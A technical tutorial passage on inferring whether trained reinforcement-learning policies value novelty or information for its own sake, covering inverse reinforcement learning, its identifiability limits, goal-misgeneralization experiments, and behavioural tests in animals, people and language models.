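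When policies and the environment are deterministic and positions are continuous, the measure counts two skills that lead to points a millimetre apart as completely distinct, so the score reaches its maximum almost everywhere. Garg and colleagues add a fixed amount of noise to the actions, which makes nearby futures overlap and leaves a high score only where the skills lead to clearly different places. Their method also keeps the learned skills close to the recorded actions. If the recordings come only from an expert that always takes the same route, the estimate will probably miss much of the control that other routes would offer, so the tester should add recordings from more varied agents before drawing the map.

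## Inferring a reward function from the policy's choices

For regression on single choices, the tester has to separately calculate a predictor for everything an option might lead to. Inverse reinforcement learning includes this calculation in the method. The tester assumes that the policy maximises its return under some unknown reward function, and searches for a function that would make the recorded choices likely. If the best one rewards unfamiliar rooms as well as points, the policy may value novelty.

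A good fit is not enough for that conclusion. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. An agent's choices show how strongly it is drawn to a state, but that attraction combines the reward it gets there with the rewards it can reach from there. Whether a policy explores as an end or as a means depends on how much of the attraction comes from each.

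### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action it prefers but not by how much. Most current methods therefore model an agent that chooses partly at random and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Formally, the agent maximises its return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, so it stays as unpredictable as the reward allows. If $f(s,a)$ is the reward function, the best policy for this agent is

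$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

with

$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q$ and $V$ now include the entropy term. With two actions and $\lambda = 1$, the agent takes an action worth 1 more than the other 73% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it almost always does.

To fit a reward, the tester writes it as a weighted sum of features, such as points collected and rooms entered for the first time, and guesses the weights. The tester then starts from any values of $Q$ and $V$ and recomputes them until they stop changing, which gives a probability for every recorded action. The tester adjusts the weights to make those actions more probable, recomputes $Q$ and $V$, and repeats until no adjustment helps.

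When moves have predictable outcomes, the adjustment to each weight $w_i$ is proportional to a simple difference:

$$\Delta w_i \propto \bar\phi_i^{\,recorded} - \bar\phi_i^{\,model}$$

Here $\bar\phi_i$ is the average total of feature $i$ in an episode. If the policy enters six new rooms per episode and an agent simulated with the current weights enters four, the weight on new rooms goes up. Fitting ends when the totals match. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that matching these totals is enough to imitate an expert but does not single out one set of weights.

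*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how much data the fit needs when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes. An error in the weights counts only to the extent that it affects the fit. More recordings will never distinguish between two sets of weights that predict the same behaviour.

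A tester with access to the network doesn't need many recordings, because the network outputs its action probabilities for any state the tester gives it. But Cao and colleagues show that even complete knowledge of those probabilities does not determine the reward.

### Why many rewards fit the same policy

Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward

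$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal, with $v$ as its value function.

The formula comes from taking the logarithm of the equation for the policy and substituting the definition of $Q$:

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

Solving for $f$ gives the formula, with $V$ in place of $v$. It remains to check that every $v$ will do. With this $f$, and with $v$ as the value of the next state, $Q(s,a)$ becomes $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The equation for $V$ then gives

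$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)/\lambda} = v(s)$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation for the value function, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, and the policy that goes with it is $\pi$.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. A maze with 100 squares and four moves per square has 400 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, since the fourth probability on each square follows from the other three. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value of $v$ for each square.

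The terms in $v$ are an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up training. A designer picks a potential function $\Phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. The agent loses on leaving a high-potential state what it gained by entering, so the optimal policies stay the same. The formula above uses $\Phi = -v$. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved that shaping also preserves the optimal policy when the agent's objective includes an entropy term. They combined this with Cao and colleagues' result to show that, in a given environment, no other change to the reward preserves that policy.

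With $v = 0$ everywhere, the reward is $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which restates the policy. Actions the policy takes more often get higher rewards, and no action is valued for what it leads to. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume an agent that looks only at the next reward. Under other choices of $v$, the same action can have a low immediate reward but lead to a more valuable state.

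This ambiguity also affects novelty rewards. Let $m(s)$ be the number of different rooms the agent has visited so far, and suppose its reward includes 1 point for each new room, which is $m(s') - m(s)$. Subtracting the shaping term $\gamma m(s') - m(s)$ leaves $(1-\gamma)\,m(s')$. If the task continues indefinitely and $\gamma = 0.99$, replacing the 1 point per new room with 0.01 points per step for each room already visited leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An optimal policy's choices therefore can't show whether the agent is rewarded for entering new rooms or for having seen many.

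### A hall and a side room

Suppose an agent moves between a hall and a side room. At each step it can stay where it is or go to the other room, and its policy gives each option probability 1/2. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

A constant reward fits this policy exactly, since an agent with no reason to prefer either room chooses evenly. Setting $v = 1$ in the side room and $v = 0$ in the hall gives a very different reward:

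| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hall to hall | −0.69 |
| Hall to side room | −1.59 |
| Side room to hall | 0.31 |
| Side room to side room | −0.59 |

All four numbers include $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or −0.69. Apart from that, the agent gets 1 for every step it begins in the side room and loses 0.9 every time it chooses to go there or stay there. The gain comes one step after the loss, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth 0.9 at the time of the choice and the two cancel. The agent picks each room half the time, although its reward function favours being in the side room.

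The two rewards lead to different predictions when the discount factor $\gamma$ changes. Starting a step in the side room is always worth 1 more than starting it in the hall, because the same moves are available from both. At $\gamma = 0.5$, that advantage is discounted to 0.5, while choosing the side room carries a penalty of 0.9, so the net loss is 0.4. The probability of choosing the side room is then $1/(1+e^{0.4})$, or about 40%.

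| Situation | Side room chosen, constant reward | Side room chosen, reward built from $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 50% | 50% |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 50% | 40% |
| Last choice before a known end, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 50% | 29% |
| Choosing the side room leads to the hall half the time, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 50% | 39% |

The final row assumes that the agent loses 0.9 for *choosing* the side room, even when it ends up in the hall. If it lost 0.9 only on arriving in the side room, the expected loss would shrink along with the expected gain, and the prediction would return to 50%. Potential shaping in Ng and colleagues' original form depends on the state the agent arrives in, so it leaves the policy unchanged whatever the doors lead to. Only a different discount or an end to the episode can then reveal the preference. Under the working definition, a preference that always cancels out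 like this doesn't count as intrinsic motivation, because the policy never gives up extrinsic reward for it.

### What a second environment can settle

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies identify the reward up to a constant if both are optimal for the same reward and their discounts or transition rules differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether they differ enough. Let $T_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under action $a$, $\gamma$ the discount, and $I$ the identity matrix, with the numbers 1 and 2 denoting the two environments. For each action, the tester writes $I - \gamma_1 T_a^1$ and $I - \gamma_2 T_a^2$ side by side, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant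 exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of independent columns, is $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of columns because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

The test is simpler if only the discount differs. The tester subtracts the table for each other action from the table for one chosen action and stacks the differences into one matrix, which must have rank $|S| - 1$. In the hall and side room, the single difference has two identical rows, (1, −1), so its rank is 1, as required. Changing the discount would therefore distinguish any two rewards there that differ by more than a constant.

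A single environment can also be enough if episodes have a fixed length. Cao and colleagues require that the reward function stays the same over time, that the tester knows the reward for the final state, and that the policy's choices account for the time left. The hall and side room meet their other conditions on the environment when episodes last only two steps.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the full reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, if a lamp in the maze switches on and off on its own schedule, an agent rewarded whenever the lamp is lit will act exactly like one that is not. The tester may not need the full reward, though. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two environments predicts the right behaviour in a third.

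*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the experimenter choose the environments. If any transition rules are allowed, a few well-chosen environments are enough to identify rewards that depend only on the state. If the choice is limited, each new environment is picked to narrow down the remaining candidate rewards as much as possible. The scale of the reward and any constant added to it still can't be determined, because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The weight on novelty therefore has meaning only relative to the weight on points.

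All these results assume that each policy is optimal in its own environment, which is a problem for frozen policies. The discount is a setting of the training algorithm, so the tester usually cannot change it after training. Retraining with another discount produces a different network, which may value different things. The tester can still change where doors lead, how reliably moves work, where the agent starts and, if the policy can see a clock, how much time is left.

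Such changes only help if the policy can detect them and adapt. Suppose it cannot, and its action probabilities are the same in both environments. If the environments pass the rank test, the only reward consistent with both is $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ plus a constant. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the policy values each of its habitual actions for its own sake. To avoid this, the tester should first check that the policy adapts when points are at stake, for example by blocking its usual route to a treasure and seeing whether it takes another.

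### Fitting a weight on novelty

To test for novelty-seeking, the tester can restrict the reward to two terms:

$$f = w_E \, r_{ext} + w_N \, n(s')$$

Here $n(s')$ is a measure of novelty such as $1/\sqrt{N(s')}$. As in the regression, the ratio $w_N / w_E$ gives the value of novelty in points, so it can be compared with the bonus weight $\beta$. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward built from a few known features is easier to identify, because the tester only has to find a few weights instead of a number for every state and action. But the fit can be precise and still wrong if the tester leaves out a feature that matters. For example, if the policy tends to choose brightly lit rooms and the unvisited rooms happen to be brighter, a fit that omits brightness will put too much weight on novelty.

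The state also has to include the visit history, which makes the calculation much larger. In a maze of four rooms, recording the current room and which rooms the agent has visited takes 32 states. With 20 rooms it takes more than 10 million, so the tester has to approximate $Q$ and $V$ or summarize the history, for example by the time since the last visit to each nearby room.

The ambiguity remains even with a larger state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the history through a small hidden memory, and notes that several such rewards can make the same policy optimal.

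As with single choices, the fit can attribute the policy's choices to novelty when the policy was actually seeking treasure. Suppose one new room in ten held a treasure worth 10 points during training, and the tester records the policy in a maze where all the new rooms are empty. A fit that uses the true map will give novelty a weight of about 1 point per room, even if the policy values only treasure. The model should instead use the chance of treasure that the policy could reasonably expect, and the recordings need to include new rooms where that chance differs.

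Next, the tester compares how well this reward and several alternatives predict choices that were not used for fitting, preferably from mazes left out of the fitting entirely. Useful alternatives are points alone, points plus information gain, and points plus a fixed reward for opening doors, which represents a habit. A network trained to imitate the policy shows how predictable the choices are. If the novelty model predicts them much less accurately than this network does, it is missing something important.

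Finally, the tester simulates agents with known weights, including zero, in the same mazes and with the same amount of data, and checks that the fit recovers those weights. Some simulated agents should seek something other than novelty, to test whether the fit can distinguish between motives. Simulated agents follow the model's assumptions exactly, but trained networks do not, so the check is worth repeating on policies trained with known bonus weights.

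### Mice in a labyrinth

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, applied most of these steps to recordings of 20 mice that moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten of the mice had been short of water and could drink at the end of one branch. The other ten had not, and their labyrinth had no water. Each mouse made over a hundred trips from its home.

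Because a mouse can become thirsty, tired or curious during the night, the researchers let the reward change over time:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a *goal map* that assigns a reward to every place in the labyrinth, and the weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ determines how much that map counts at time $t$. The weights must be limited to slow drift because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, a reward that can change at any time is ambiguous at every time step.

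Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a 5 by 5 grid. The agents' reward combined a "home" map and a "water" map. They generated 200 runs, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. A model with two maps recovered the true maps and weights accurately, but a model with three maps predicted the remaining runs just as well, so prediction alone did not show how many goals the agents had.

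The method found a water map and a home map for the thirsty mice. For the other mice, it found a map that the researchers call "explore" and describe as spreading reward broadly over the labyrinth. A reward that was exactly equal everywhere would predict random choices, so the map is informative only in contrast to the others, such as one that draws the mouse home. Because the reward depends on place and time but not on where the mouse has already been, it can represent a mouse that likes being out in the labyrinth, but not one that looks for parts it has not seen.

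*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the reward depend on the animal's last few states. Its model also lets the animal switch between hidden goals, with a probability that depends on the animal's location. The model outperformed versions without this history on two sets of animal recordings. The computation grows quickly with the length of the history, since 127 places give 16,129 possible pairs and over two million triples. A history of only a few states cannot represent whether a mouse visited a corner an hour ago.

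Most of these studies can check an inferred reward only against more behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also compared it with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, in mice that explored an arena without any explicit reward. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine signal. This suggests that the method captured something real about the animals, but it leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained.

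### Do people pay to see something new?

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, fitted models with both extrinsic and intrinsic reward to human choices. Their 57 participants moved through a network of 61 images by choosing one of three discs under each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. One goal was easy to reach and the other two were almost impossible. A side branch of 50 images contained no goals, and most moves within it led to another of the 50 at random.

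For 17 participants, the easy goal was the one worth 4 francs. After finding it, they had no financial reason to look further, but some kept going into the random branch. The 21 participants whose easy goal was worth only 2 francs spent more time there, and searched for just as long in the last episodes as in the earlier ones. An ideal information-seeking agent would have searched less once there was little left to learn. The researchers conclude that novelty drove the exploration, and 1,500 simulated novelty-seeking agents reproduced the main patterns. The researchers caution that this only confirms the fit after the fact, because they had fitted the model to the same participants.

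The result is mixed evidence for an intrinsic motive. Participants explored even with no prospect of more money, which suggests such a motive, but the prospect of more money made them explore more, so a single fixed weight on novelty would describe them badly. The task may also matter. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an earlier experiment in which novelty-seeking also explained people's choices best, but it suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead.

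### Goals or planning errors?

So far the tester has assumed that the policy pursues its reward well, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, behaviour cannot reveal goals. They treat a policy as the output of a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into actions. A policy that keeps opening doors to empty rooms may value new rooms and plan well, or it may value only treasure and plan badly because it overestimates the chance of finding any.

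Every policy can be decomposed into a planner and a reward function in many ways. A perfect planner produces the policy if it is given a trivial reward for doing whatever the policy does. A planner that does as badly as possible produces the same policy if the sign of that reward is reversed. A planner that ignores its reward and outputs the policy is compatible with any goal. Observing the policy in more environments does not rule out these decompositions, because each can fit the behaviour in all of them.

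Choosing the simplest decomposition does not reliably rule out these degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and prove that the degenerate decompositions come within a small constant of the simplest one. Any decomposition has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the degenerate ones add only a few lines to that. The true goal and the true planner will often take longer to describe, since the program also has to specify how to separate the two.

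The usual reply is that people infer each other's goals from behaviour with the help of shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that a tester can make such assumptions explicit. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions are needed but argue that observation cannot supply them. Some assumptions can at least be checked separately. Modirshanechi and colleagues asked their participants to draw the network from memory afterwards, and 30 of the 57 correctly reproduced the whole path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal. Failure to learn the way is therefore unlikely to explain why these 30 kept exploring.

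The tester can try to measure a trained network's planner, for example by training similar networks on known rewards, recording how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, and including those errors in the model of the unknown policy. If networks trained only on points enter useless rooms 5% of the time, a similar rate in the unknown policy is no evidence that it values novelty. This calibration assumes that the similar networks' goals match their training rewards. If some of them had come to value new rooms because exploring had earned points, the tester would count that preference as a planning error and then overlook the same preference in the policy under test.

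## Changing the reward, the goal and the price of information

A tester who controls the environment isn't limited to recorded choices. They can remove the reward, move the goal or make the policy give something up to get information, creating situations where the plausible explanations predict different actions. These experiments can separate explanations that someone might seriously propose, such as habit, searching for treasure and a preference for novelty, though they don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann.

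### Paying people for puzzles

Psychologists developed the free-choice measure for an experiment of this kind. Behaviourists, who dominated psychology at the time, held that behaviour depends on external rewards and punishments, which implies that paying people for an activity should make them do more of it (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019, *Beyond Reinforcement*).

In 1971, Edward Deci tested what happens when people stop being paid for a task. He had 24 students work on a block puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second session only, half of the students received a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long the student kept working on the puzzle when they could read magazines instead. The table shows the average time spent on the puzzle during those eight minutes.

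| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 248 s | 314 s | 199 s |
| Never paid | 214 s | 206 s | 242 s |

Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* reports the effect as a relative drop of 77.6 seconds. Between the first and third sessions, the time paid students spent on the puzzle fell by about 50 seconds, while the time unpaid students spent on it rose by about 28. The evidence was weak because each group had only 12 students.

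Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children drew to get a certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and some received nothing. A week or two later, when no certificate was offered, the children who had expected one spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with about 18% for the surprised children and 17% for those who had received nothing. The surprised children had received the same certificate, so the drop came from drawing to get the reward, not from the reward alone.

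Researchers disputed the size of the effect for years. In 1994, Cameron and Pierce concluded from a meta-analysis that it was minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies and found that free-choice behaviour fell by 0.40 standard deviations when people were rewarded for doing a task, 0.36 when they were rewarded for completing it and 0.28 when they were rewarded for doing it well. Their *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Deci was defending his own discovery, so his side's account of the dispute calls for some caution. Even if his figures are right, an experiment needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

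### Removing the reward from a policy

Deci's students knew that the payments had stopped, but a frozen policy that never observes reward cannot detect such a change. Switching off the reward changes none of the network's inputs, so the policy gives the same action probabilities as before. It keeps opening doors whether or not it is intrinsically motivated, so its persistence is not evidence of intrinsic motivation.

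The experiment makes more sense for a policy that has memory and observes its rewards. The agents in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) are an example, because their network receives the previous action and its reward with each observation. A tester can set that reward input to zero and see whether the policy still explores.

But the policy also learns from seeing no reward. Suppose that every training maze had ten rooms and exactly one treasure. With each empty room, the chance that the next one holds the treasure rises, from 1/10 to 1/9 and then 1/8. A policy that explores only to find treasure should therefore search all ten rooms, so only what it does afterwards is informative. Suppose instead that half of the training mazes had treasure in about every second room and the other half had none. After three empty rooms,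 the chance that the next room has treasure falls from 1/4 to 1/18, and the same kind of policy should soon stop if walking carries any penalty. The tester has to work out these expectations from the training mazes before interpreting the result.

A policy that has always observed its rewards can't distinguish "no reward" from "reward hidden". One solution is to include episodes with hidden rewards in training, with an extra input that marks them. Another is to feed the policy rewards recorded in a different episode, which look normal but don't depend on what the policy does.

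The other adaptation is to unfreeze a copy of the policy, continue training it with all rewards at zero, and record which behaviours fade first. The order depends heavily on the training algorithm, so it doesn't reliably show which behaviours the policy values most. In the simplest policy-gradient method, for example, a return of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so no behaviour fades.

Many algorithms also train a value network, which estimates $V(s)$, and update the policy according to how much better or worse a step turned out than this network predicted:

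$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose a treasure was worth 10 points and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value network has learned that the state just before the treasure is worth 10 and the state before that is worth 9. When the treasure stops giving reward, the step that collects it gets $\delta = 0 - 10 = -10$, so training makes that step much less likely. The step before gets $\delta = 0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, so its probability doesn't change at first. Earlier steps become less likely only as the value network lowers its estimates.

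Opening a door early in the episode happens many steps before reaching the treasure, so this behaviour will tend to fade late *even if the policy opened the door only to find treasure*. Algorithms that spread credit over several steps weaken this pattern, but they still put the largest penalty on the steps closest to the missing reward. Many algorithms also reward randomness in the policy, which gradually weakens all of its behaviour.

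It is fairer to compare exploration with a behaviour that is equally far from the reward and clearly a means to it, such as walking to a visible key that opens the treasure room. If the policy keeps exploring long after it stops fetching the key, that is some evidence that it doesn't explore only for treasure. The method seems untried for this purpose, and its results should count for little until someone has checked it on policies trained with known bonus weights.

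### Moving the goal

A tester can also keep the reward the same and move the object that earns it. The best-known experiment of this kind is by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

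The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

An agent that runs right will pick up some coins by accident, so a count of coins means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. With so many levels the difference is not due to chance, but it may only mean that the trained agent died or got stuck less often. In one level, the agent kept jumping against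 the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues also had a person pick the right one of two candidate reward functions that their own method had inferred, then trained an agent further on it. This agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, so many of the coins that the original agent missed must have been within reach. The method is proprietary, so others can't easily check that figure.

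To test whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the value network gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its estimates. A tester therefore can't assume that a policy pursues whatever its value network rates highly.

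The experiment clearly shows that the agent learned the wrong goal, but not whether it moves right *for its own sake*. The agent gives up reward by running past the coin, as the working definition requires, but the definition also requires that moving right can't lead to reward and that the policy can detect this. In training, moving right always led to the coin. The policy has no memory and sees one frame at a time, so it can't learn during the test that the old rule no longer holds. The agent may be running right out of habit, or as a means to a reward that used to be there.

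*CoinRun* is also a poor test of novelty-seeking, because running right keeps bringing new terrain onto the screen. A better level would start the player in the middle, with familiar ground on the right, unfamiliar ground on the left and the coin in plain view.

Another experiment, *Keys and Chests*, comes closer to showing a means that became an end. The agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only chests give reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

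Spending time on keys reduced the agent's discounted reward very little. With a discount factor of 0.999, 50 extra steps lower the value of the last chest by only about 5%. Sometimes the agent also got distracted by the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. That looks more like a response triggered by the sight of keys than a considered preference for owning them.

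### Two doors and a button

None of these experiments measures how much reward an agent would give up to find something out. A simple test with two doors can measure this. A reward of 1 point is equally likely to be behind either door. Before choosing a door, the agent can press a button that reveals where the reward is, but pressing it deducts $c$ points.

Without the button the agent gets 0.5 points on average. With it, the agent always gets the reward and keeps $1 - c$. Pressing pays as long as

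$$1 - c > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad c < 0.5$$

In the other version of the test, a random draw assigns the agent a door before it decides whether to press, and the agent can see which door it has. Pressing reveals whether it will get the reward but can't change the result. The agent gets 0.5 points on average if it doesn't press and $0.5 - c$ if it does, so pressing never increases its average score.

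This follows the usual definition of the value of information. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) defines it as the change in the return an agent *could* achieve with the information, rather than the return its current policy gets. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that pay to observe their rewards, and estimates the value by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one. It notes that paying to learn a state's reward makes sense only if the agent can avoid that state. An agent with an assigned door can't avoid the state behind it.

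Now suppose that the agent values one bit of information at $\beta$ points, whether or not it can use it. It will stop pressing at a cost of

$$c^* = 0.5 + \beta \quad \text{if it chooses the door}$$

$$c^* = \beta \quad \text{if the door is assigned}$$

For example, an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ pays up to 0.6 when it can choose and up to 0.1 when it can't.

### Estimating what a bit is worth

To estimate $\beta$, the tester offers the button at many different costs and records how often the policy presses it. If the policy chooses partly at random, a logistic curve is a reasonable model:

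$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\dfrac{c - uR/2 - \beta}{\tau}\right)}$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the agent chooses the door and 0 if the door is assigned, $R$ is the size of the reward, and $\tau$ measures how random the choices are. With an assigned door, $\beta$ is the cost at which the policy presses half the time. Some costs should be negative, meaning the policy earns a small payment for pressing. Otherwise the tester can't locate the threshold of a policy with $\beta = 0$ or detect a policy that avoids information.

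Habit is the main source of error. If the policy pressed the button thousands of times in training because it helped, it may keep pressing it when the door is assigned. A policy may also be unsure which version it is in. If it puts a 20% chance on still being allowed to choose, the information is worth $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ points, and it will behave exactly like a policy with $\beta = 0.1$.

Doubling the reward helps distinguish these explanations because it also doubles the practical value of the information. The table shows the most each kind of agent should give up to get that information.

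| Agent | Chooses, $R=1$ | Chooses, $R=2$ | Assigned, $R=1$ | Assigned, $R=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses information only as a means | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also values one bit at 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Carries its habit over from the useful version | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gives a 20% chance to choosing when the door is assigned | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A cruder habit might ignore the cost, and then there would be no threshold to find. An agent might also be more curious about larger rewards, so its $\beta$ would grow with $R$ and look like confusion in the last two columns. The first two columns help in that case, because an agent that uses information only as a means should never give up more than half the reward for it.

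The policy must be able to distinguish the two versions, but training it on the assigned version is risky. If pressing the button lowers the reward in that version, training will teach the policy not to press and may remove the preference the tester wants to measure. It is safer to teach the difference through another decision. For example, the tester could train the policy with a ticket that opens both doors and works only when the agent has a choice. A policy that buys the ticket only in that version has learned to distinguish the two without any training on whether to press the button.

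The tester should also check whether the policy uses what it learns. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that current language agents often come across unexpected, highly relevant information and ignore it. If a policy accepts a penalty to learn which door hides the reward and then picks a door at random, it wasn't pressing the button as a means to the reward. But the tester can't conclude that it values knowing the answer, because it may not have understood it.

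### Useless information in animals and people

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two macaque monkeys a choice that closely resembles the assigned door. On each trial a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets and a few seconds later got a large or small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One colour led to a symbol that showed how large the drink would be, while the other led to a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

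The monkeys might have used the information to prepare for the drink, for instance by tensing their cheeks. In another task, an informative symbol therefore always appeared before the drink, and the monkeys chose only whether to learn the drink's size immediately or a little later. Both preferred to know immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one, which rules out an attachment to a particular colour. Researchers could test a frozen policy with memory by making the same swap in the middle of an episode.

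The monkeys didn't give up any water for the information, so these results show that they preferred to have it but not how much they valued it. In later experiments, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found that monkeys would sacrifice some water to see the outcome of a gamble early, and Bennett and colleagues (2016) found that people would pay money for advance information that they couldn't use.

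It is still unclear what the monkeys valued. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the monkeys may have disliked being uncertain, or that the pleasure of seeing the symbol for a large drink outweighed the disappointment of seeing the symbol for a small one. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops an explanation based on savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to a reward. It applies this explanation to a later experiment in which targets were informative always, half the time or never, and monkeys preferred the more informative ones.

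A version of the two-door test can help distinguish savouring from a preference for information. The tester replaces the reward of 1 behind one door with a penalty of 1. The button still reveals one bit, so an agent that values information for its own sake should give up as much reward to press it as before. An agent that enjoys expecting good things has less reason to press it.

### Do trained agents pay at a loss?

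In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on trained models so far. They gave seven open-weight language models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer by itself or give up points to use an expert's answer, and a correct answer earned 1 point either way. At the largest deduction for waiting, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own would have left it with 0. Depending on the model, they still asked the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

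These models clearly gave up points to get answers that couldn't raise their score. A model that placed a fixed value on the expert's answer should ask less often as the waiting penalty rises, but most of them did not. If the models had been maximising their score, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 would have reduced asking by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 14.4. In five of the models, just adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased asking, by up to 23 percentage points. Mentioning the expert's waiting time seems to work partly as a cue to ask.

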